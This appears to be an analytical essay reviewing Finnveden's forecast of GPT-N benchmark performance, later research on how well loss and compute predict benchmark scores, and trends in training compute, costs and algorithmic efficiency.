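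| Target score | Loss, straight line | Compute relative to GPT-3 | Loss, S-curve | Compute relative to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.36 | 100 times | 1.23 | 1,000 times |
| 95% | 1.31 | 250 times | 1.06 | 26,000 times |

Gaining the last 5 points requires 2.5 times the compute on the straight line and 26 times on the S-curve. A forecast of "near-optimal" performance therefore depends heavily on which score counts as near-optimal, and Finnveden gave no exact figure.

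He forecast that near-optimal scores would take at least about 1,000 times GPT-3's compute, or 3 × 10^26 FLOP. He would have been somewhat surprised if a hundredfold increase had been enough, but thought that a further hundredfold increase might be. He thought models would more likely than not reach such scores with 100,000 to a million times GPT-3's compute, or 3 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP. These figures assume naive scaling. Allowing for better software and for bottlenecks such as data, he was inclined to lower the estimate by about a factor of ten.

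Finnveden expected a model with near-optimal scores to be easy to adapt to customer service, routine assistance and simple research support, but probably not to most human work. He didn't equate such scores with human-level intelligence, because models often solve benchmarks through statistical regularities that the designers missed, and none of these tests involves long-term planning or new scientific ideas.

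### How the forecast has done

Finnveden first tested his extrapolation in April 2022, when he added the scores of Google's PaLM to his graph in *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”*. In May 2023 he added PaLM-2 and GPT-4. Google had not announced PaLM-2's size or training data, so he relied on figures leaked to the press, 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion tokens. For GPT-4 he used Epoch AI's estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

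| Model | Compute relative to GPT-3 | Ahead of the fit | On or near it | Behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 8 times | SuperGLUE | Common sense, reading | Sentence completion, pronoun resolution, question answering |
| PaLM-2 | about 23 times | Much the same pattern as PaLM | | |
| GPT-4 | about 64 times | ARC (school science questions) | HellaSwag (everyday events) | WinoGrande (pronouns), DROP (reading with arithmetic) |

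PaLM also gained a lot on ANLI, which Finnveden found impressive but unsurprising if the category follows an S-curve. PaLM's and GPT-4's average scores were on trend. PaLM-2's was consistent with the trend, given how little he knew about its compute.

This is a good record, but it was easy to achieve. GPT-4 used less than two orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3, while the forecast concerned increases of three to six orders of magnitude. OpenAI had also published GPT-4's results on only four of the benchmarks, all nearly saturated, so the average covers a very small sample and doesn't show the large differences within it.

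The models may have done worse than the average suggests. Developers had improved their methods since 2020, and GPT-4 had received further training after its main run. Finnveden would have expected both changes to put the newer models ahead of a trend based on GPT-3, and concluded that they were perhaps slightly behind it.

PaLM's position on the graph may bias the result the other way. Google reported no comparable loss, so Finnveden inferred one from the model's 540 billion parameters and 780 billion tokens. The joint law gives about 1.52 nats. But GPT-3's measured loss was 8 per cent above that law's prediction, and if PaLM's was too, its loss would be about 1.64. The fitted curves predict lower scores at that loss, so PaLM's actual scores would be further above the trend.

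### Moving the axis to the Chinchilla law

The Chinchilla study appeared shortly before the PaLM update, and Finnveden noted at once that it undermined the horizontal axis. He couldn't simply switch to Chinchilla's scaling law, because the two studies' losses aren't comparable.

For the 2023 graphs, he took each GPT-3 model's measured loss, used the 2020 laws to find the fewest parameters and tokens that should reach it, and put those two numbers into the Chinchilla formula to get a new loss. The new axis shows only the part of that loss above the irreducible term. He could have used each model's real size and its 300 billion training tokens, but he suspected that OpenAI's training settings had kept the small models from making full use of so much text. The two methods differ in equivalent compute by a factor of about 4 for the smallest GPT-3 model and 1.6 for the largest.

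This conversion brought the projected scores closer even before he added any new model. He estimated in a reply to a reader that a 90 per cent average was about one order of magnitude of compute away and 95 per cent about three, or 2 × 10^26 and 2 × 10^28 FLOP counting from GPT-4.

It is hard to say how much of the shift comes from the new law. One reader of the PaLM post extended the published curves by eye and concluded that 10^25 FLOP would now give the performance previously expected from 10^27. Finnveden replied that this comparison used the 2020 compute law, whereas his own projection already assumed that training text would grow faster than that law recommends. The saving over his projection should therefore be smaller.

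The same correction lowers the compute projected for reaching a given score but raises the compute projected for training a model with a given number of parameters. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on AI timelines includes an estimate of the second kind, for a neural network comparable in size to the human brain. When Finnveden put Chinchilla's larger text requirement into his copy of her calculation, the median compute rose by about two and a half orders of magnitude.

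### Does equal loss mean equal ability?

Finnveden's method requires that models with the same loss get the same benchmark scores, whether they are small models trained on a lot of text or large ones trained on less. He was willing to assume this for GPT-like models that differ only in size and amount of training data. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that the usual S-curve fits also assume that a single average loss is enough to predict every task and that the relationship between loss and score is logistic.

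The evidence is mostly favourable in the narrow case Finnveden had in mind. For each task in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, all of the runs fall on one curve of score against loss, whether the models trained repeatedly on the same text or on paraphrases of it. The models are tiny, but the test is close to the one that matters because it mixes model sizes and ways of supplying data.

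The assumption gets weaker once developers change the training recipe or the network's design. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varied the strength of weight decay during pretraining and then fine-tuned the models on reasoning tasks. Lower pretraining loss generally went with better reasoning after fine-tuning, but in three of five groups of models, a model with lower loss sometimes did worse than one with higher loss. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) also reports that, of two network designs, the one with slightly lower training loss had worse task scores.

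The relationship between loss and benchmark scores also depends on which text is used to measure the loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) compares models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, the RedPajama models appeared to improve sooner when loss was measured on C4 text, but the C4 models appeared to be ahead when it was measured on computer code.

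So the assumption was reasonable for the eight GPT-3 models, which shared a design and a dataset, but it is much less reasonable for placing PaLM or GPT-4 on the same curve. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, reduced the benchmark scores of 77 models to a few underlying abilities. The first, a general ability, accounts for nearly 80 per cent of the variation. The same proportional increase in compute raised it about three times as much in the Llama-2 family as in the older Pythia family. They found that, across families, ability on simple benchmarks still predicted scores on harder tasks, and did so better than compute.

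### Testing the predictions on held-out models

Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) tested a method close to Finnveden's on 36 models with 11 architectures. The researchers estimated each model's loss from its size and training data, then converted that loss into the compute needed to reach it with an optimal split between model size and data. They fitted S-curves to the weaker models' benchmark scores and used the curves to predict the stronger models' scores.

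Predictions one order of magnitude ahead had an average error of 6 percentage points on combined benchmark scores. The error grew with distance, and the method worked only with models that had already made some progress on the benchmark. Individual tasks were less predictable. Errors were below 10 per cent for more than half of them but much larger for a minority, especially multiple-choice tasks.

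An error of 6 points is often small enough for predicting the score of a planned run, but too large for setting a compute budget. On the hypothetical S-curve above, a score of 84 per cent takes a tenth of the compute needed for 90 per cent, while a score of 96 per cent takes about 70 times as much as 90 per cent does.

Lourie and his co-authors were more pessimistic about individual tasks. They re-examined an earlier study of 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39 per cent. On the other 28, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or were too noisy to use.

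Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable only if its scores followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. A sudden rise counted as a failure even if an S-curve might describe it, so that figure isn't the share of tasks that could ever be predicted. The results also depended on the set-up. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one study but improved cleanly in another, which used a different number of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Still, assuming that a single benchmark will scale smoothly is a considerable risk. Finnveden's average over categories reduces that risk, but a developer can't use it to predict which ability will arrive first.

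One response is to leave out the loss altogether. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted accuracy directly to compute with

−ln Q = A / C^α

where Q is the accuracy, adjusted for guessing where necessary. If ten times the compute halves the left-hand side, a score of 40 per cent rises to 63, then 80, then 89. The formula produces an S-shaped curve with only two constants.

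The Apple team trained models of up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on 12 benchmarks. On runs that used more compute than any used for fitting, the direct formula had an average relative error of 2.0 per cent. Predicting loss from compute and then accuracy from loss had an error of 6.4 per cent with an S-curve and 6.7 per cent with a straight line. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the larger errors to compounding, since a small error in the predicted loss becomes a larger one in the predicted score.

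Their result undermines Finnveden's method less than it appears to. The largest held-out run used only 6.7 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. The direct formula also assumes a constant ratio of tokens to parameters, which the GPT-3 models don't have. Krajewski and colleagues have a version for varying ratios, with separate terms for model size and amount of training text, but its error on held-out runs was 6.4 per cent, about the same as when predicting scores through the loss.

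In a test that extrapolated further, neither loss nor compute was clearly the better predictor of benchmark scores. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) used the first 80,000 steps of one model's training to predict its scores after 1.4 million steps. Across ten benchmarks, the typical error was 5.9 points using loss and 5.5 using compute. It fell to 2.4 using measures of how well the model predicted each step of a worked solution to the task.

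Scores are harder to forecast when a model must generate an answer than when it chooses one from a list. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, studied the Pythia models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Forecasts from compute became reliable only when the largest model in the fit was within about two orders of magnitude of the target. On that evidence, a fit to GPT-3 could not reliably forecast performance at even the nearest of Finnveden's milestones. When the team replaced compute with the probability that each model gave to a correct written solution, the fitted constants were stable over a much longer range, about five orders of magnitude. Like the result of Patel and colleagues, this suggests that the difficulty comes partly from using loss on general text as a proxy for a particular skill.

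The GSM8K fit also shows how badly a curve can mislead about the limit of performance. Its constants imply that no amount of compute would lift the Pythia recipe above roughly 14 per cent on a single attempt. But the errors that Krajewski and colleagues report on the same benchmark imply that their held-out models, whose training data included mathematics and code, scored about 58 per cent. The ceiling was specific to the Pythia models and their training data, so a forecaster who applied it to language models in general would have been wrong.

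### Scores that rise while the loss stays put

All these methods give a model one score for its pretraining. Developers now do a great deal after pretraining that changes the score.

Pretraining teaches a model to predict what people wrote next, including their mistakes. Post-training, which includes fine-tuning on good answers and reinforcement learning, makes the model more likely to give a correct or useful answer. A model can improve greatly at this without getting better at predicting ordinary web text. Reasoning at the time of use, in which the model writes out intermediate steps or makes several attempts before answering, can also improve its answers. This reasoning doesn't change the model's parameters, so its pretraining loss stays the same.

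Schaeffer and colleagues measured how repeated attempts affect benchmark scores, counting a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. By their fitted curves, the largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters, solves about 2 per cent of GSM8K problems with one attempt and roughly 90 per cent with 10,000, although its parameters, training compute and loss are the same in both cases. A user would still need to recognise the correct attempt, which is easy if a program can check the answer but hard otherwise, so the higher figure is a limit on what better selection could achieve.

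Allowing more attempts also makes the scaling curve steeper. In the GSM8K fit, the exponent on compute rises from 0.12 for one attempt to about 0.3 for a very large number of attempts. On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, Krajewski and colleagues likewise found that extra attempts helped more when more compute had gone into training. A projection from single attempts would therefore underestimate how much a larger model gains when users can try repeatedly.

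A comparison by Patel and colleagues suggests that pretraining-style loss is a poor predictor of how post-trained models rank on benchmarks. They took 18 reasoning models from six families, with between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters, and tried to predict their ranking on six hard tests of mathematics, science and programming. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, loss on web text scored 0.36 and a weighted loss on written reasoning scored 0.33. A combination of their worked-solution measures scored 0.81 on tests that they had not used to choose it. Because the models differ in family and size as well as post-training, the experiment can't show how much of the weak correlation between loss and ranking is due to post-training.

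A forecaster can still draw a curve from loss to score, but it holds only for a given post-training method and a given amount of reasoning per question. A curve based on GPT-3's few-shot scores therefore holds only for 2020 levels of both. Ruan and colleagues partly addressed this by fitting curves to models weaker than Llama-2 7B, with and without step-by-step reasoning and voting among several answers. They report that the curves reliably predicted the gains from these techniques in stronger models. This approach works only for techniques that have already been tried on small models, so nobody in 2020 could have used it to include reinforcement learning for reasoning in a projection from GPT-3.

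## Checking the budget against what developers can and do spend

Finnveden estimated that reaching near-optimal benchmark scores would take between a thousand and a million times GPT-3's compute. Whether anyone will pay for a training run that large depends on the price of a FLOP, how quickly that price falls and how quickly budgets grow.

### What a billion dollars buys

The cost of a training run is its FLOP budget divided by the number of FLOP a dollar buys. Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* uses 2.4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, so $1 billion buys 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP, about 760 times GPT-3's compute. Finnveden marked $1 billion on his graph and noted that it was close to DeepMind's yearly spending. At his price, training with a thousand times GPT-3's compute would cost around $1 billion, and training with 100,000 to a million times as much would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion.

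Finnveden's price for compute was probably too low. He had doubled the FLOP per dollar in Cotra's draft report because he thought transformers used their chips efficiently. His figure implies that GPT-3 cost $1.3 million to train. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, got $1.65 million from the advertised price of Google's chips, assuming the chips always ran at full speed. They thought $4.6 million was closer to the real cost. At that cost, a dollar would have bought 6.8 × 10^16 FLOP, and $1 billion would have bought less than a third of the compute Finnveden calculated.

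Redoing the calculation for 2026 requires a chip's peak speed, utilisation and hourly rent. Nvidia's H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second in a 16-bit format. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s for 72 days, and Epoch AI estimates that the run used 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which implies a utilisation of 40 per cent. At that utilisation, an H100 delivers 1.4 × 10^18 useful FLOP an hour. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two hourly rents for mid-October, $2.74 in transactions and a median of $3.53 in advertisements.

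The newer B200 rented for $6.75 an hour in September, according to 정 (2026), a Korean news report titled *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. Microsoft AI's GB200 chips belong to the same generation. If they rent for the same price, the 4.2 million chip-hours of the MAI-Base-1 run would cost $28 million.

| Basis | FLOP per dollar | FLOP for $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Finnveden's price, 2020 | 2.4 × 10^17 | 2.4 × 10^26 |
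| H100 at $2.74 an hour, 40% utilisation | 5.3 × 10^17 | 5.3 × 10^26 |
| H100 at $3.53 an hour, 40% utilisation | 4.1 × 10^17 | 4.1 × 10^26 |
| MAI-Base-1's chip-hours at $6.75 each | 2.2 × 10^17 | 2.2 × 10^26 |
| H100 bought for $26,000 and used for four years, 40% utilisation | 1.9 × 10^18 | 1.9 × 10^27 |

A developer who rents by the hour in 2026 therefore gets at best about twice as much compute per dollar as Finnveden assumed for 2020, or slightly less with MAI-Base-1's utilisation. The improvement over the $4.6 million estimate for GPT-3 is nearly eightfold.

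The last row covers only the chip. An owner also pays for servers, networking and a building, plus about 15 cents an hour for electricity. We can compare these prices with the training cost of a real model, Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the cost at around $500 million. That is about 10^18 FLOP per dollar, which falls between the figures for renting and for buying the bare chip.

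### From a price to a date

Finnveden reported Cotra's best guess that hardware would become ten times cheaper every eight or nine years, but thought faster progress was plausible. Epoch AI calculates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49 per cent more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 36 to 66 per cent. At that rate, a tenfold improvement takes just under six years. Performance per dollar hardly improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

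GPU rents, however, have risen in 2026. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports increases since January of 35 per cent for the H100, 120 per cent for the B200 and 160 per cent for the H200. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the rise to a surge in demand, including from Anthropic's coding tools and open models. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows H100 contract prices rising from $1.45–1.95 an hour in October 2025 to $2.10–2.70 in April 2026. A forecaster who assumed that a FLOP gets steadily cheaper would have been wrong about the direction of prices this year, at least for developers who rent.

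Cheaper chips account for a small part of the growth in training runs anyway. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute of the largest language-model runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while their cost has grown 3.5-fold. With a starting point and a growth rate, the date follows:

years = log(target FLOP / current FLOP) / log(yearly growth)

Finnveden thought near-optimal scores more likely than not at 3 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP. Starting from Grok 4 in mid-2025, developers would get there in these years:

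| Growth in compute | 3 × 10^28 FLOP | 3 × 10^29 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold a year, the trend since 2020 | 2028 | 2029 |
| 2.5-fold a year | 2030 | 2032 |
| 1.49-fold a year, constant spending on improving chips | 2035 | 2041 |

The date depends mostly on spending. In the fastest row, where costs grow 3.5-fold a year from Grok 4's $500 million, the two runs would cost about $12 billion and $75 billion. Those figures are roughly a tenth of what Finnveden calculated at 2020 prices. He expected hardware improvements to cut costs about tenfold within five to ten years.

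Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training runs, and warns that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop lengthening. If a run would take much more than a year, its developer would do better to wait for newer chips and methods.

### Extending the trend in spending

Lohn and Musser extrapolated the steepest trend available, which OpenAI researchers had reported in 2018. The compute of the largest models had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. At $450 per PF-day, a model on that trend would have cost over $450 million by the end of 2021 and more than annual US GDP by June 2026. If chip prices had halved every two years, the cost would still have passed GDP by May 2027. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would have to break within two or three years, and might have broken already.

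The trend of compute doubling every 3.4 months had broken. GPT-3 used 3,640 PF-days when the trend predicted 20,000, and by July 2025 the trend would have reached about 4.5 × 10^29 FLOP, 900 times the training compute of Grok 4. But compute still doubled about every five months, which is enormous growth. They were also right about cost, for a reason that had little to do with chip supply. They roughly estimated that 35 million accelerators reached data centres each year, whereas Nvidia, the dominant supplier, reportedly shipped 3.76 million data-centre chips in 2023.

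Also in 2022, Epoch AI projected compute directly, without separately forecasting prices or budgets. It assumed that compute would keep doubling every six months, then slow to doubling every 20 months, the pace of Moore's law. Its simulations gave 75 per cent weight to a slowdown after about 8 years, 20 per cent to 12 years and 5 per cent to 18. The median projection for the largest training run was 8 × 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and 4.7 × 10^28 in 2030.

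Grok 4 used six times the median projected for 2025 and more than three times the top of the interval, 1.4 × 10^26. The interval was too narrow to cover the year's largest training run because every simulated path was a smooth curve, even though the growth rate and the date of the slowdown varied. Real models scatter around a trend, and the largest run of a year is by definition at the top of the scatter. The 2030 figure now looks easy to reach, since compute would need to grow only 2.5-fold a year from Grok 4.

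Scharre (2024), in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, separates spending from hardware improvements. He assumes that training costs initially double every 10 months and that the doubling time lengthens by 1.5 months each year, because he estimates that private companies can spend at most tens of billions of dollars. He calls the rate of slowing arbitrary. He projects a training run using about 1,000 times GPT-4's compute, or 2 × 10^28 FLOP, by the late 2020s or early 2030s.

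Developers are on course for the early end of that range. They would pass 2 × 10^28 in late 2027 at the current growth rate, or in 2029 if growth fell to 2.5-fold a year. Scharre's cost projections have been too low so far, since Epoch AI's figure of 3.5-fold growth a year means that costs double every six or seven months. His spending limit is still untested, because a $500 million run is far below it.

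### Starting from power and chips

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that a training run as large as 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, would probably be feasible in 2030 if developers were willing to pay for it.

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Power at one campus, 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP |
| Power across many US sites, 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
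| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data, including images and video | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays between successive steps of training | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

The power estimate starts from the training of Llama 3.1 405B, which needed 27 megawatts for chips and supporting equipment. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would take 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips in 2030 to do four times as much work per watt, 8-bit arithmetic to double that, and the run to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much as Llama's, or about 6 gigawatts.

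The same run would need almost 20 million H100s or their equivalent. If one developer could get a fifth of the world's supply, that supply would have to be about 100 million. The study's median projection for 2030 was well above that. After accounting for chips shared among several companies and used to serve customers, the study still projected enough for a single run of 9 × 10^29 FLOP.

Construction has kept up so far. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have that of 3.7 million by January 2028. At 40 per cent utilisation, Colossus 2 could complete 5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, ten times the compute used to train Grok 4. To reach 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2030, the largest data centre would have to grow 1.9-fold a year from 1.5 million. The computing power of the AI chips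 sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year.

The assumptions about who gets the chips look weaker. The study assumed that one developer could have 10 to 40 per cent of the supply and use about 80 per cent of that for training. Epoch AI has since estimated that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went on serving customers. Even if all the rest had gone into a single run, it would have used 5 to 7.5 per cent of the world's supply, against the study's 8 to 32 per cent. The leading companies' share is growing, though, so the study's range may still prove right for 2030.

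Epoch AI did not consider whether anyone would choose to pay for 2 × 10^29 FLOP, which would cost about $380 billion at October 2026 rental prices. If compute per dollar grew 49 per cent a year for four more years, the cost would fall to about $77 billion. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times its 2025 budget, but that has to cover all its research as well as the compute its customers use.

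### The runs themselves

| Model | Year | Training FLOP | Relative to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 1 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 2 × 10^25 | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 4 × 10^25 | 130 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 1.2 to 5.7 × 10^26 | 400 to 1,800 |
| Grok-3 | 2025 | about 4.6 × 10^26 | 1,500 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | 1,600 |

These are outsiders' estimates, except those for GPT-3 and Llama. The GPT-4.5 range combines Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days with the table's assumption of 40 per cent utilisation. In remarks reproduced in *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model, OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said the company had to train across several clusters because no single one had enough compute.

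From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the compute used in the largest training run grew about 4.2-fold a year. A run reached Finnveden's first milestone, a thousand times GPT-3's compute, in early 2025, and it cost less than he had calculated.

Grok 4 is still the largest training run in Epoch AI's published overview, and no public compute estimate seems to exist for any closed flagship model of 2026. When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. Such an estimate may be useful to a regulator, but it can't be used to test a projection from compute to scores, because it already assumes that the two are related.

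### Why GPT-5 was smaller

Until 2025, each whole-numbered GPT used around a hundred times as much compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to continue that trend. Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released months earlier.

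The explanation is a change in post-training, the training that follows pretraining. Developers used to use about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, they found ways to use much more reinforcement learning productively, in models that reason before answering. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In its example, a model that would have taken $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training needs only $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. Epoch AI warns that the tenfold figure is based on limited data and varies with the benchmark.

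OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But reinforcement learning on a bigger model takes more compute for every experiment, and it requires tasks and data that OpenAI may not have had. Anthropic was also ahead in coding. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the publication Transformer he believes OpenAI regarded GPT-4.5's coding as a disaster next to that of Anthropic's smaller model. So OpenAI probably pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model and released that.

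This concerns only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on research compute was about $5 billion in 2024 and was projected to reach $9 billion in 2025, and developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A forecaster who assumes that a company's whole compute budget goes into the final training run of its next model will therefore greatly overestimate the size of that run.

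Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but nobody outside the company can check whether the prediction was right without an estimate of the model's compute.

### Adding reinforcement learning to the budget

If post-training takes a fraction r of the pretraining compute, the total is

C = 6ND × (1 + r)

When r was 0.01, a forecaster could ignore post-training compute. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase this compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, r would rise from 0.01 to 1 in eight months, and a pretraining law would then account for half of the total training compute. Epoch AI expected such fast growth to last little more than a year, since once post-training is a large part of the total, each further tenfold increase would multiply the total by nearly as much.

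The compute used in reinforcement learning is also harder to count. The model first generates attempts at a task, at about 2N FLOP per token, and then learns from some of them, at another 6N. The total ranges from little more than 2N per generated token, if the developer discards most attempts, to about 8N, if it trains on all of them. It is also unclear whether the count for a small model should include the compute that went into a large model that wrote its training text. The small model's 6ND leaves this out.

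Adding r to an old projection doesn't fix this. Reinforcement learning raises scores without lowering the loss, so a given score now takes less pretraining compute, while post-training takes more. GPT-5 suggests that the drop in pretraining was larger than the growth in post-training in 2025. That may not continue, since the tenfold saving came from putting compute into a neglected stage of training, which developers can only do once.

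### How fast algorithms improve

Better methods also reduce the compute needed for a given result. In 2020 Finnveden said he would not be surprised if training methods became 10 to 100 times more efficient within five years, a gain of 1.6 to 2.5 times a year. Published estimates of the yearly gain now vary from about 3 to 60 times, largely because they measure different things.

| Yearly improvement | What the figure measures |
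|---|---|
| 2.5 to 2.8 times (Scharre) | Training compute for the same performance from a language model |
| About 60 times | Training compute of the cheapest later model that matches an earlier model's benchmark score |
| 5 to 10 times (Gundlach and colleagues) | Price of running a model that gets a given benchmark score |

The first figure is the closest to what a compute projection needs. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives a rate close to 3 for the compute needed to reach a given loss.

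The figure of 60 applies to developers who are catching up. To match last year's best model, they can train a small one on text that stronger models wrote and concentrate on the skills that benchmarks test. This saves compute, but a developer at the frontier has no stronger model to copy. A rate of 60 times a year also can't hold for long. Compounded over the six years since GPT-3, it would shrink Finnveden's first milestone from 3 × 10^26 FLOP to about 7 × 10^15, which one H100 could do in 17 seconds. At 3 times a year, the same milestone would shrink to 4 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly more than GPT-3 used.

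*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measures the price of using a model, not the cost of training one. That price also falls when chips improve or when a developer trains a small model for longer, and longer training takes more compute. A forecaster who divided a training budget by 5 or 10 for each year would be mistaking a fall in the price of use for a fall in the cost of training.

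Even at the rate of 3, dividing by 3 for every year since 2020 counts one reduction in compute twice if the projection has already moved from the 2020 law to the Chinchilla law. Chinchilla's way of splitting compute between model size and training data was itself one of the algorithmic improvements included in that rate.
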